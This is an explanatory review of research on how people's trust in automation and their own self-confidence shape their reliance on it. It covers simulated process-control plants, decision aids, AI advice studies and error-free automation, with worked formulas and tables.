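A correlation between trust and use does not show which affects the other. People may use a controller more because they trust it, or they may come to trust a good controller because they use it and see it succeed. The controller's competence could also affect both directly. Muir and Moray's finding that trust fell after harmless flaws makes it less likely that trust merely reflects results, but it does not show that the fall in trust caused people to switch to manual control.

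Muir predicted that trust in a machine would rest first on its predictability, then on its dependability and finally on faith. Muir and Moray instead found that faith mattered early, which Lee and See attribute to a written description of the automation's purpose given to operators. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students, then with engineering students, but did not reproduce the early importance of faith. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout.

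FORRT's online atlas of replications records a failed replication of *Trust in automation. Part II*, the published version of this work. The failure concerns how trust develops and does not refute the link between trust and use. But participants in the replication mostly used automatic control, whereas Muir and Moray's had not, so people's general readiness to let automation control a pump differs between groups or periods.

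### Adding self-confidence

Lee and Moray tested their suggestion in an experiment published in 1994, the second in John Lee's dissertation. Participants again operated the simulated plant during faults, but this time they rated their confidence in their own manual control as well as their trust in the automatic controllers. The two ratings together corresponded to how participants divided the work between manual and automatic control.

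The analysis again used a time series, this time with the use of automatic control as the outcome. A model with the main ingredients can be written as

use(t) = φ × use(t−1) + A × [trust(t) − self-confidence(t)] + bias + noise

The first term is inertia, the tendency to carry on as before. The second term contains the current ratings. The bias is each person's standing preference for automatic or manual control.

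Suppose φ is 0.7, each point of difference between the ratings adds 4 percentage points of use, and the bias is 15. Someone who trusts the controller 3 points more than themselves will settle at 90% automatic control. If a fault reverses the difference, their use will fall gradually to 66% on the next trial, then 49%, 37% and 29%, eventually settling at 10%. An observer who looked only at the first trial after the reversal would conclude that this person relies on a machine they trust less than themselves.

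John Lee reports that the model explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much participants used the automatic controllers. These figures are high for research on human behaviour, but they are for the whole model, which includes other factors besides trust and self-confidence.

Inertia alone could produce a figure of this size. If use depended only on past use and noise, with a φ of 0.8, past use would explain φ², or 64%, of the variance, and the ratings would explain none. The bias term can also explain much of the variance. If half the participants kept a pump on automatic about 90% of the time and the other half about 10%, differences in individual bias would explain nearly all the variance, even without the ratings. Measuring what trust and self-confidence contribute requires comparing the fit with and without the ratings, or predicting the behaviour of people whose data were not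 used to estimate the coefficients.

A good fit also does not confirm the comparison rule, because this equation has no threshold at the point where trust equals self-confidence. Gao and Lee list a nonlinear relation between trust and reliance among the consistent findings of this research, so a straight line is probably only an approximation.

John Lee's third experiment makes the model more credible. It repeated the second with different faults, and trust and self-confidence again described the use of automation. The individual biases also corresponded to participants' general attitudes towards automation, which suggests they were real preferences and not just numbers that improved the fit. The importance of these biases is consistent with Parasuraman and Riley's conclusion that large individual differences make the use of automation hard to predict.

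*Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) reports that before severe accidents in the simulated plant, operators switched to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible. But when a disturbance impaired their manual control, very few switched to automatic, even when continuing by hand led to a catastrophic failure. This fits the theory badly, because people who compared trust with an accurate view of their own ability should have switched to automatic when they had trouble with manual control.

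The two situations were not equally severe. Operators could hardly stay with a controller that did not work at all, but with impaired manual control they could still do something. They may also have blamed the plant for the trouble and remained confident in themselves, in which case they would have been following the comparison rule with badly calibrated self-confidence. Or they may have been too busy with the emergency to consider changing modes. Only ratings taken during the emergency could separate these explanations, but stopping participants to ask for a rating would change what they did next.

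### The feedback trap

When operators take over a pump because they have little trust in its automatic controller, they stop seeing how well the controller performs, so they don't get the evidence that would raise their trust.

People can observe some automation without relying on it. Gao and Lee call this mode-independent automation and give the example of radar, which air traffic controllers can observe working even when they do not accept its information. They call automation mode-dependent if people can judge it only by using it, as with the sorting function of a photocopier.

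Their model gives a sense of how much this matters. When the operator cannot see the automation's performance, their belief about its capability drifts back towards its initial value:

belief(n) = belief(n−1) + (1/b₀) × [initial belief − belief(n−1)]

Take an operator whose initial belief in a controller was 0.6 and whose self-confidence is 0.5. A fault lowers the belief to 0.2, and engineers then repair the controller so well that its true capability is 0.9. If the operator can watch it from manual control and closes a fifth of the gap at each step, their belief passes 0.5 on the third step. If they cannot see it and b₀ is 20, it takes 28 steps. And if their initial belief had been 0.45, they would never go back, however good the controller had become. (These values are invented, and the calculation leaves out the further lag between belief and trust.)

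People who have switched to manual control may return to the automation out of curiosity, because they are busy, or because an experimenter requires it. In Jieun Lee's experiments, trust recovered when people went on to experience the machine without errors, but an operator who stays in manual control for good does not get that experience. A plant could display the setting that the idle controller would have chosen, so that operators could compare it with their own.

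Besides the trap, recovery can also be slow because a poor enough start apparently lowers people's opinion of a machine for some time afterwards. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people to identify the dominant colour in an image with the help of an automated aid. Trust rose when the aid's reliability started at 70% and improved, but declined when it started at 50% and improved.

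Self-confidence can go uncorrected in the same way. An operator who always leaves the pump on automatic does not learn how well they would control it by hand, and may also lose the skill through lack of practice. They could overrate or underrate their skill for months without finding out. So even where the rule describes how people choose, the information they use depends on their earlier choices.

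### Delegating to a person, and comparing students with pilots

The theory takes its idea of trust from relations between people. In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) tested whether people delegate to a machine as they would to a colleague. Participants ran a pasteurisation plant and could delegate control of a pump to an automatic controller. One group knew it was automatic, while the other thought it was another operator. Any difference between the groups therefore came from what participants believed about their partner.

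According to Lee and See's summary of the results, trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when the partner was a machine than when it was a supposed human. Participants who thought others saw them as less trustworthy were more likely to hand over the pump to the supposed human, but not to the machine.

Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that people feel ultimately responsible for what a machine does under their supervision, but feel they share responsibility with a human partner. The experiment did not vary responsibility, so this remains a plausible guess. If it is right, a company could reduce its operators' use of automation, without changing their trust in it, by holding them personally accountable for its mistakes. Lee and See also cite a study in which people said they preferred an automated aid to a human one but were more likely to disuse it, so stated preferences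 can be a poor guide to use.

Victor Riley's 1996 experiment with students and pilots compared different people instead of different partners. The more self-confident students gave the automation fewer tasks, as the theory predicts. But they also trusted it less and were less used to automation, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

The task had no direct connection to a real system, so the pilots' flying skill was of little use. A student's confidence in a laboratory task may also mean something different from a pilot's. A better test would raise the self-confidence of randomly chosen participants, for example by giving them easier practice, while leaving the automation unchanged.

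### Ratings, samples and open handover

Plant experiments collect a lot of data from each person, which can make the samples look larger than they are. Twelve people who each complete 60 trials provide 720 ratings of trust, but only 12 independent examples of how a person balances trust against self-confidence. Because individual bias affects the results so much, another 12 people could produce noticeably different ones. For example, Jieun Lee's students used automatic control much more than Muir and Moray's participants did.

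Asking for ratings after every trial may also change what people do. Someone who has just rated the controller 3 and their own control 8 may feel inconsistent leaving the pump on automatic. Repeated ratings also prompt people who would otherwise have acted from habit to compare the machine with themselves dozens of times. To test this, researchers could ask half the participants for ratings only at the end and see whether their use of automation differs. Williams, in *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, treats trust and self-confidence as hidden states to be inferred from behaviour as well as ratings. Such a model might need fewer questions, but researchers could not use the same behaviour as independent evidence that trust causes reliance.

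In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators performed four simultaneous tasks in each of four five-minute trials. They could switch automation on or off for any task, and a prompt suggested using it when their performance dropped. Their trust ratings did not predict whether they switched it on, whether they followed the prompts, or how long they left it on. Whether the automation was 70% or 90% reliable also made no significant difference.

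The kind of task mattered much more. Without a prompt, aviators turned on automation for resource management in 59 of 68 trials and for target tracking in 51, but for communications in only 25 and for system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high.

This is not a direct test of the theory, because Ranes and colleagues did not ask the aviators how confident they were in themselves. With 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust. The aviators also rated the automation once per trial, while their use of it varied mostly between tasks, so an overall rating was unlikely to predict it. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that the close link in the pasteurisation plant holds wherever people can switch automation on and off. The plant's operators had up to three days to form an opinion of three similar controllers.

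The choice in all these experiments is also more visible than the one an operator makes while an alarm is silent. A participant has to change a setting to hand a pump over to automatic control, and has to do the work of controlling it after taking it back. Relying on a silent alarm requires no decision, and checking for oneself may take only a glance at a gauge. A participant who never touches the mode switch will score 100% or 0% for reliance, depending on its initial setting, whereas someone who does nothing while an alarm is silent always appears to rely on it.

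Operators can also learn more from a pump on automatic than from a silent alarm. They can see the pump's effect on the plant within the same trial, and a fault visibly reduces output, whereas a silent alarm gives little such feedback. The inertia that Lee and Moray measured probably occurs in both settings, but their coefficients for trust and self-confidence describe people who could switch between manual and automatic control and had just been asked their opinion of the automation.

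## Tests of trust against self-confidence in decision tasks

The plant operators handed a whole job to the automation and later took it back. In baggage screening, quality control or diagnosis, people make a long series of separate judgments, often with automated advice on each one. The evidence for the comparison rule is weaker in these tasks, and one of the most direct tests found evidence against it.

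### A better aid and a worse one

In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, 80 students at Tel Aviv University used the lengths of bars on a screen to judge whether products were faulty. Working alone, they had an average sensitivity (d') of 1.79. Half then worked with a more sensitive aid (d' 2.6) and half with a less sensitive one (d' 1.05). If people follow the comparison rule and judge both the aid and themselves accurately, they should accept every cue from the better aid and ignore the worse one.

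Each student did 60 practice trials and 60 test trials alone, then rated their confidence in the decisions they had just made. After 80 practice trials with the aid, they rated how much they trusted it, then worked with it for another 200 trials. Both ratings came before these 200 trials, so what students did in them could not have influenced the ratings. Half the students learned after every test decision whether they had been right, while the others got this feedback only in practice.

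On the five-point scale, students trusted the better aid (3.35 on average) about as much as they trusted themselves (3.48), although it clearly performed better than they did. They trusted the worse aid much less (2.53). Under the rule, students with the worse aid should therefore have worked alone, but the aid's cues still influenced them. Students who trusted their aid more also relied on it more (r = 0.31), while self-confidence did not correlate with reliance, compliance or the joint d' of person and aid. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that their results do not support the rule.

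The results fit a strict threshold less well than an S-shaped curve, under which people sometimes rely on a machine they trust less than themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer compared group averages, so some students with the worse aid may still have trusted it more than themselves.

Feedback changed students' reliance on the aid more than their reported trust in it. It doubled reliance on the better aid, from 0.6 to 1.2 on the criterion-shift score, and raised joint d' from 2.0 to 2.5. According to the paper's abstract, feedback also increased trust, but the results show no significant effect. Average trust in the better aid was 3.4 with feedback and 3.3 without. Feedback also raised students' confidence in their aided decisions, from 3.2 to 4.0 with the better aid, though those decisions depended partly on the aid.

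### How much reliance was right

Wiczorek and Meyer regard any use of the worse aid as misuse, because students who ignored it would have kept their own d' of 1.79. But even a poor aid carries some information. The ideal criterion shift described earlier allows for this, and gives a different picture:

| Aid | Feedback | Observed reliance | Ideal reliance | Observed joint d' | Joint d' with ideal use |
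|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Yes | 1.2 | 1.23 | 2.48 | 2.83 |
| Better | No | 0.6 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Worse | Yes | 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.61 | 1.98 |
| Worse | No | 0.2 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 1.98 |

The ideal figures are for a person with a d' of 1.79 who combines their own evidence with the cue as well as possible. They assume the aid's mistakes are unrelated to how difficult a picture is for the person.

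With feedback, students relied on both aids almost exactly as much as they should have. Without it, they relied on both about half as much as they should have. By this standard, students on average did not misuse even the worse aid.

Yet joint d' with the worse aid was only 1.6, whereas ideal use would have raised it to 1.98. The right average shift does not help much if people apply the cue unevenly. Suppose a student accepts the worse aid's cue without looking in 23% of trials and ignores it in the rest, instead of weighing it against what they see. Their joint d' would be 1.6 and their reliance score 0.37, which is between the scores of the two groups with that aid. A student who did the same with the better aid in 31% of trials would have a joint d' of 2.0 and a reliance score of 0.49, close to what students without feedback achieved.

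Tiredness could also have lowered their scores. The aided trials always came last, and no group worked unaided throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether d' would have fallen from 1.79 to 1.6 without any aid.

### Why only trust correlated with reliance

The correlation of 0.31 comes from all 80 students, who each had one of two very different aids. Students with the better aid trusted it more and relied on it more, and its accuracy alone could explain both. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the difference between the aids would produce a correlation of roughly 0.25 even if trust made no difference to reliance among students with the same aid.

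Self-confidence had no such advantage, because all the students did the same task and rated their confidence before seeing an aid. Also, with 80 people, a correlation weaker than about 0.22 in either direction would not be statistically significant. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that trust matters more than self-confidence, and it does not rule out a modest effect of either.

### The wish to contribute

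Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat the aid as a teammate. People may feel that they should contribute to the decision, even if this makes the result worse, and that they should make some use of the help they are offered. These feelings would lead them to use a good aid too little and a bad one too much.

Wiczorek and Meyer support this with research on advice between people. In one experiment, experts accepted about 20% of the advice they got from novices, and even novices accepted no more than 40% of the advice they received. In another, by Bahador Bahrami and colleagues, pairs of people with unequal ability did worse together than the better member did alone.

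The teamwork explanation fits the results, but so does uncertainty about the aid. Students had 80 practice trials to learn how good their aid was, and someone who was still unsure would also give its cues a middling weight. Wiczorek and Meyer did not ask students how responsible they felt or vary who was responsible for the decision. They suggest varying this in future, for example by changing how much of the decision the aid makes. The teamwork explanation would be much stronger if people then relied more or less on an equally accurate aid while their trust in it stayed the same.

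They also recommend that people and aids share a decision only when the two use different information or methods. Otherwise, whichever is better at the task should do it alone.

### Choosing whether to switch an aid on

De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis obtained results closer to the rule in a 2003 experiment where people planned routes and could choose to use an automated aid. According to Colleen Patton's 2023 dissertation, *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, participants were less likely to use the aid when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in it. They also used it more when it was more reliable. But those who planned badly on their own were no more likely to use it than those who planned well. This is compatible with the rule, under which people act on how good they think they are, whether or not they are right.

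Patton ran three experiments of this kind. In the first, 150 students matched package codes on one half of the screen while a truck slowly filled on the other. Once the truck was full, they had three seconds to dispatch it. An aid told them when to do so and was right in 13 of 15 trials. After trying the task with and without the aid, they decided twice whether to turn the aid on, once with easy codes and once with hard ones. Self-confidence exceeded trust by the most among students who never turned it on and by the least among those who turned it on both times.

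Hard codes distracted students from the truck task, and their on-time dispatches fell from 63% to 57%. But their confidence in doing the task by hand hardly changed (6.55 out of ten with easy codes and 6.33 with hard ones), which suggests they didn't notice they were doing worse. This may explain why their use of the aid hardly changed either.

Making the assisted task harder had a larger effect. In the third experiment, 86 people steered a ship and had to work out which other ship was hunting or shadowing it. An aid highlighted suspicious ships. With two other ships, people trusted themselves slightly more than the aid and used it in 45% of trials. With 15 ships, trust exceeded self-confidence by 0.97 points and people used the aid in 78% of trials. With 28 ships, the gap was 1.18 points and people used the aid in 83% of trials.

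These three results lie close to an S-shaped curve that crosses 50% almost exactly where trust equals self-confidence, with a steepness (k) of about 1.4 per rating point. The rule predicts this pattern for groups, but three points are easy to fit, and people may also have used the aid more simply because more ships meant more work. Among individuals, the difference between trust and self-confidence explained only about 10% of the variation in use (r = 0.32). Self-confidence alone correlated with use nearly as strongly (r = −0.28), and trust alone much more weakly (r = 0.12).

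Wiczorek and Meyer found the opposite: trust mattered and self-confidence did not. Much of the conflict may come from what each experiment varied, because a rating that hardly varies cannot predict much, even if people take the trust or self-confidence it measures fully into account. Wiczorek and Meyer gave people different aids for the same task, so trust differed widely between groups while average self-confidence stayed the same. Patton's third experiment gave people the same aid for tasks of different difficulty. Average trust stayed between 3.2 and 3.5, while average self-confidence fell from 3.3 to 2.2.

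When all Patton's participants faced 15 ships, the correlation between self-confidence and use was only −0.18. Wiczorek and Meyer would probably not have detected an effect of that size with 80 students.

### How closely trust tracks behaviour

Patton also reviewed correlations between people's trust ratings and their use of automation. The average was about 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variance in use. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from a group of only six people.

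The average combines different behaviours. The nine correlations that Patton lists for reliance, meaning agreement with an aid when it reports no problem, are all positive and average about 0.20 when weighted by sample size. The correlations for compliance with alerts range from −0.22 to 0.45. People who trust an aid more tend to look at it less (an average correlation of −0.31), but that figure comes from only two studies with 41 people in total.

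Most of these studies compare different people, so they can find a weak correlation between trust and use even when trust affects how much each person uses an aid. Someone who rates an aid 4 may simply give higher ratings in general than someone who rates it 3. If both lower their rating by a point after a failure and use the aid less, trust matters to each of them, though the correlation between people may be close to zero. Patton found too few published figures to calculate how trust and use change together when an aid becomes less reliable, but in the studies that tested this, both usually fell.

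Trust can also change while an aid's reliability stays the same. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, trust in the worse aid fell from 2.53 to 2.25 over the 200 trials, while trust in the better one did not change. Patton cites an experiment by Moray, Rodriguez and Clegg (2000) in which an aid's reliability affected trust but not self-confidence. Well-calibrated people should respond this way, since a worse aid doesn't make them worse at the task.

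### Confidence in general and in the case at hand

People are surer of some answers than of others, which a single self-confidence rating for a whole block of work cannot show. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded confidence separately for each answer. In one of their experiments, 27 students solved visual puzzles by inferring the missing panel of a pattern. They chose an answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own.

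In the 206 cases where student and AI disagreed, each extra point of student confidence lowered the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42% (odds ratio 0.58). Students adopted the AI's answer in 82% of cases when their confidence was 1 and in 36% when it was 5. The analysis controlled for whether the student and the AI were right, so the effect does not arise only because confident students had better answers.

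The effect is much clearer than anything Wiczorek and Meyer found for self-confidence, but both results can be true. A student who made ideal use of the better aid in that study would follow its cue in about 61% of pictures, where the student's own evidence was weak, and rely on their own judgment in the rest. Confidence would then matter in every decision, but an average rating for the whole block would not show this. People with high and low average confidence could use the aid equally over 200 trials while each deferred to it on the pictures they found hard.

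This is probably the best explanation for the missing effect of self-confidence, but Cohen and colleagues' analysis does not prove it. The analysis was exploratory and did not separate differences between answers from differences between students, so some of the effect may come from generally confident students who rarely switch. An experiment could settle this by collecting both a general rating and a rating for every answer from the same people.

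Cohen and colleagues did not ask students to rate their trust in the AI for each puzzle either, so they tested only the self-confidence side of the comparison. Resisting advice when confident is also not always wise, since only 37% of students' first answers were right, but their average confidence was 3.7 out of 5.

### Choosing before or after seeing the advice

Patton attributes the conflict with Wiczorek and Meyer to a difference between choosing to switch an aid on and responding to one that is always present. People who choose in advance have not yet seen the aid's answer, so they can go only by their general opinion of the aid and of themselves. Once the answer is on the screen, they can judge that specific answer.

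Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people in the United States to plan four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before planning each event, participants rated their confidence in their own planning and in an AI system's information on the same seven-point scale. They could then request advice or write the plan without it. Those who requested advice had more confidence in the AI and less in themselves, as the rule predicts.

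*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz tournament in which the same people made both kinds of choice. Twenty-three experienced quiz players competed in nine teams, with 16 AI systems as potential teammates. For some questions, teams had to decide beforehand whether to let an AI teammate answer on its own or to mute it. For others, the humans agreed on an answer, saw the suggestions and confidence levels of two AI teammates, and then settled on the team's answer.

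When teams chose in advance whether to use an AI, they relied on its record, and its recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether they muted it. One team muted an AI right after it answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a question whose answer was Christ. Teams also picked their AI teammates before each round. At the in-person event, their preferences corresponded closely to the points each AI earned (a rank correlation of 0.76).

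When teams could see the AIs' suggestions, they rarely discussed an AI's record. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave for revising their answers. Teams cited agreement between AIs for 55% of these decisions, their own knowledge for 35%, and a particular AI's reputation for only 2%. Players may not always have voiced their reasons, and an AI's reputation may have affected how they interpreted its explanations. Still, the contrast supports Patton's view that general trust matters more when people choose in advance.

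Self-confidence seems to matter in both situations. Teams that had no first answer, or little confidence in it, adopted an AI's suggestion 96% of the time. Teams could also become overconfident. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team rejected the right answer 64.5% of the time.

The Army aviators described earlier do not fit this explanation well. Like Patton's participants, they chose when to switch automation on, but their trust did not predict their choices. Choosing in advance may make general trust more relevant, but it does not guarantee that a trust rating will predict the choice.

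### Lasting trust, momentary trust and the timing of ratings

People differ in how readily they trust machines in general, but this tendency may not predict well how much they trust a particular machine at a particular moment. If some studies measured only the general tendency, that could explain why trust seemed to have little effect on reliance in them.

Before the experiment, Ranes and colleagues asked aviators six questions about their general readiness to trust automation. After each trial, they asked 12 questions about the system the aviators had just used. Aviators who were more ready to trust automation in general gave the system higher ratings (p = 0.047), but neither measure predicted their use of automation.

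The distinction between lasting and momentary trust therefore does not explain this result, although the sample was far too small to detect a correlation as weak as Patton's average of 0.15. The second questionnaire also covered a whole trial with four different tasks, so it did not truly measure momentary trust.

The timing of people's ratings may matter more than the kind of trust they rate. In Colombatto and colleagues' first experiment, people chose whether to take advice from an AI. Confidence in the AI grew among those who took the advice, and self-confidence grew among those who declined it. The second experiment randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or not, and those who received it ended up with more confidence in both the AI and themselves. Ratings collected after people choose can therefore match their choices even if confidence did not cause those choices.

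Patton's participants rated their trust and self-confidence only after choosing whether to use the aid. Patton used this order in the first experiment so that the questions would not influence the choice, but the choice may have influenced the answers. Someone who has just declined the aid may report higher self-confidence to justify that decision. Some of the link between ratings and use in those experiments may therefore reflect the effect of the choice on the ratings.

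Colombatto and colleagues' first experiment avoids this problem because people rated both themselves and the AI before each decision. Of these studies, it most clearly supports the tendency Lee and See described. But participants could request advice without penalty and could ignore it.

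## Team performance when the automation makes no errors

Most of the aids in these experiments made mistakes, so people had some reason to overrule them. If a machine is never wrong, overruling it cannot make the result more accurate. Suppose its reliability, R, is 1, and a person working alone is right in a share h of cases. If the person follows the machine in a share r of cases, chosen at random, and works alone in the rest, the general accuracy formula becomes

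team accuracy = r + (1 − r)h.

When a person decides a case without the machine, a certain success becomes a success with probability h, the person's own accuracy. If h is 0.80, team accuracy is 80% with no reliance, 90% if the person follows the machine half the time, 98% if they follow it nine times in ten, and 100% with full reliance. The largest possible loss from not relying on the machine is 1 − h, which is 20 percentage points for this person but one point for someone who is right 99% of the time.

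Under the comparison rule, this person will always rely on the machine unless they underrate it and overrate themselves by more than 0.20 in total, as with a trust of 0.80 and a self-confidence of 0.85.

People often work out their own answer first and think about overruling the machine only when the two answers differ. Because the machine is always right, they differ exactly when the person is wrong. If u is the chance that the person then yields,

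team accuracy = h + (1 − h)u.

With an h of 0.80, the person and the automation disagree in 20 of every 100 cases. Someone who yields to the automation in half of those disagreements is right in 90 cases, and someone who never yields is right in 80.

The two formulas give the same accuracy when r equals u, but they describe different amounts of work. A person who hands over half the cases at random does half the work, while a person who yields in half of all disagreements first works through every case. Both agree with the machine 90% of the time, which would look like heavy reliance in the second person even though they kept their own answer in half of the disagreements.

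### Silence that is always right

In the earlier alarm example, 100 of the 1,000 periods contained an event. An error-free alarm would sound in those 100 periods and stay silent in the other 900. Anyone who responds to every alert deals with all 100 events, and intervening in the silent periods would prevent no others because no events occur in them.

Suppose that a person working alone wrongly sees an event in 20% of uneventful periods. If they rely on their own judgment in 40% of the silent periods, or 360 periods, they will intervene needlessly 72 times, and joint accuracy will fall from 100% to 92.8%. A more careful person might check the equipment in those 360 periods and never intervene wrongly. Joint accuracy would then stay at 100%, but at ten seconds each, the checks would take an hour and find no events.

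The person can't spend that hour on their other tasks, so an experiment that scores only the monitored task will miss much of the benefit of relying on a perfect alarm. To measure that benefit, the experiment needs a second task or some other penalty for checking.

The ideal criterion shift has no finite value when the negative predictive value (NPV) is 1, because the alarm's silence should outweigh a person's own evidence of an event, however strong that evidence is.

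During quiet periods in Wickens and colleagues' drone simulation, student pilots with an error-free alarm spent less than half as much of their time watching the gauges as pilots with no alarm did. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, however, an error-free alarm did not clearly improve tracking early in a trial. A perfect alarm may free little attention if people gave the monitored task little to begin with, or if they keep checking it out of habit.

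Hillesheim and Rusnock (2016), in *Predicting the Effects of Automation Reliability Rates on Human-Automation Team Performance*, note that most research finds good team performance when automation is perfect. They cite Dixon and Wickens, who found that an error-free auditory alert helped people detect system failures during simulated reconnaissance flights. They also cite a 2007 experiment by Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman on military command decisions. People made less accurate decisions when the automation was less reliable, but they also became more complacent as reliability rose.

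### An error-free teammate in a game

Hillesheim and Rusnock studied Space Navigator, a tablet game in which a coloured spaceship appears every two seconds and the player draws a route to the planet of the same colour. Players gain points for ships that arrive and lose points for collisions. In some games, an automated agent drew a straight line to the correct planet for any ship that had been on screen for two seconds without a route. Players could redraw the agent's routes.

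Thirty-six volunteers averaged 5,027 points in a five-minute game when playing alone. In a simulation that Hillesheim and Rusnock fitted to the volunteers' games, the average with the agent was 7,116, or 42% more. The simulated scores did not differ significantly from the real ones. Some of the gain may be due to practice, since each session began with a game without an agent.

The agent never chose the wrong planet, but it did nothing to avoid collisions, so a player who redrew a route might have been preventing one. Hillesheim and Rusnock designed the game so that a player could improve on the agent's performance, but they do not report what the agent would have scored alone. The formula for R = 1 describes the choice of planet in this game, but not the final score.

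The teams also fell far short of the best possible result. About 150 ships appear in five minutes, and each is worth 100 points on arrival, so a team could earn up to 15,000 points before bonuses by delivering them all. Relying more on the agent would not have closed that gap, because its straight lines would still have crossed.

Hillesheim (2017), in *Analysis of Human and Agent Characteristics on Human-Agent Team Performance and Trust*, tested 48 other players in four-minute games without telling them how reliable the agent was:

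| Agent's reliability | Average team score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6,435 |
| 95% | 6,436 |
| 90% | 6,184 |
| 80% | 5,717 |
| 70% | 5,406 |

Players did no better with a perfectly reliable agent than with one that was 95% reliable. The earlier simulation had predicted a much steeper decline, with teams doing worse than unaided players once reliability fell to 90%. Its simulated players redrew wrong routes but did not otherwise adapt to a worse agent, whereas real players evidently compensated for one wrong route in twenty. They were probably able to because they already had to watch the ships for collisions. Someone who relies on an alarm and has stopped looking has no such chance to notice when it fails to sound.

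### An easy task that people kept for themselves

*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reports a smart-home experiment in which 82 students set the lights in four rooms to given levels. They could move a slider or delegate the job to a simulated voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different one for each room. The assistants made no errors during the first 12 trials.

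Even so, students delegated each room's lights in only 34–38% of trials. In 9% of trials, they delegated a task and then did it by hand. At the end of the block, they rated their trust in the assistants at about 46 out of 100 and their confidence in doing the task without them at about 92. The comparison rule predicts that an average student with these ratings would work manually, and the students mostly did.

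This was disuse in that the students neglected a perfect machine, but it probably reduced their accuracy very little. Lopez and colleagues do not report how accurate the settings were, but moving a slider to a given number is easy, and there was no deadline or penalty for mistakes. If students were right 99% of the time by hand, delegating every task instead of 35% would have raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point. Delegating more might have saved them some effort if pressing the buttons to delegate was quicker than moving the slider.

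In the second block of 48 trials, the living-room automation became only 60% reliable while the other three rooms remained error-free. Trust in the automation in those three rooms rose from about 46 to about 65 among students with a single assistant, but stayed slightly above 40 among students with four. Both groups had seen equally good performance in those rooms, so their ratings seem to have depended on what they compared that performance with. Even students with a single assistant delegated the lights in those rooms in only about half the trials.

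### Does relying more raise the score?

The formulas imply that a person who relies more on error-free automation will score higher, other things being equal. This is difficult to test by comparing people. If researchers measure reliance as agreement with the machine and performance as accuracy, the two figures are identical, because agreeing with a machine that is always right is the same as being right. They will therefore correlate perfectly, regardless of what the participants were thinking.

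Students in Dixon and colleagues' study, for example, agreed with an error-free alarm's silence 93% of the time. Because the alarm was always right, every disagreement in the other 7% of silent trials was both a failure to rely on it and an error. The students therefore performed less than perfectly, but the figure is not separate evidence that low reliance made them less accurate.

To avoid this circularity, researchers can measure how often people check the automation or how much work they hand over to it. They must also account for skill. An expert with an h of 0.95 who follows the automation in 20% of cases has an expected accuracy of 96%, while a novice with an h of 0.60 who follows it in 80% of cases has an expected accuracy of 92%. The expert does better despite relying less, although both would improve by relying more. If skilled people are also more self-confident and so rely less,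 the correlation between reliance and team score could be zero or negative.

Hillesheim grouped players by how often they redrew the agent's routes and how much this varied between games. The 13 players who complied least with the agent averaged 6,235 points and the 27 who complied most averaged 6,036, a difference of about 3% that was not statistically significant. The comparison combines games at different levels of reliability, so it does not test the formula for a perfect agent. Redrawing a route could also prevent a collision, and Hillesheim did not separate useful redraws from needless ones. The result does show that a player can intervene often without lowering the team's score when the automation is correct about only part of the job.

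A cleaner test would measure each person's accuracy without an aid, give everyone an error-free aid for the same decisions, and record how much they check it. It could then compare people of equal skill who checked different amounts. The formula shows how needless reversals affect accuracy, but we don't yet know how much people gain on other tasks by checking less, which this test could measure.

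### Why people overrule a machine that is always right

People in experiments seldom know that a machine is perfect, and they cannot learn it from experience alone. A machine with error rate e has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of getting n cases right in a row, which falls below 5% once e exceeds about 3/n. After 100 faultless cases, a person still cannot rule out an error rate of nearly 3%.

Showing that the machine is better than a moderately skilled person takes much less evidence. A machine that was right only 80% of the time would have about a 4% chance of getting 14 cases in a row right, so someone who is right 80% of the time could conclude after 14 faultless cases that the machine is probably better. But the average student in the smart-home experiment used each room's automation only about four times in the first block. Automation that was right only 60% of the time would have a 13% chance of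 getting four tasks in a row right, so the students' doubts were not unreasonable.

Those doubts could also persist, as in the pasteurisation plant, because the assistants reported on a task only when a student had delegated it, so students who doubted them and did not delegate saw no reports that might change their minds.

A perfect machine can appear to make mistakes. Suppose a person with an h of 0.80 gets no feedback and assumes that their own answers are right. The machine's answers differ from theirs in 20 cases out of 100, so they conclude that it is 80% reliable. A person with an h of 0.60 sees 40 apparent errors and concludes that it is 60% reliable. The people who would gain most from relying on the machine therefore see the most apparent errors. Feedback corrects this impression, which may be one reason it doubled reliance on the better aid in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment.

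People can also lose trust in automation that works as designed. Hillesheim describes a user of Honeywell's Independent LifeStyle Assistant, a home-care system, who complained that it had not recognised a change in her routine. The system had no such function, but she stopped trusting it and stopped using it. From her point of view this was sensible, because the product did not do what she wanted. An experimenter who judged the system only by its specified functions would have recorded no errors and an unjustified loss of trust.

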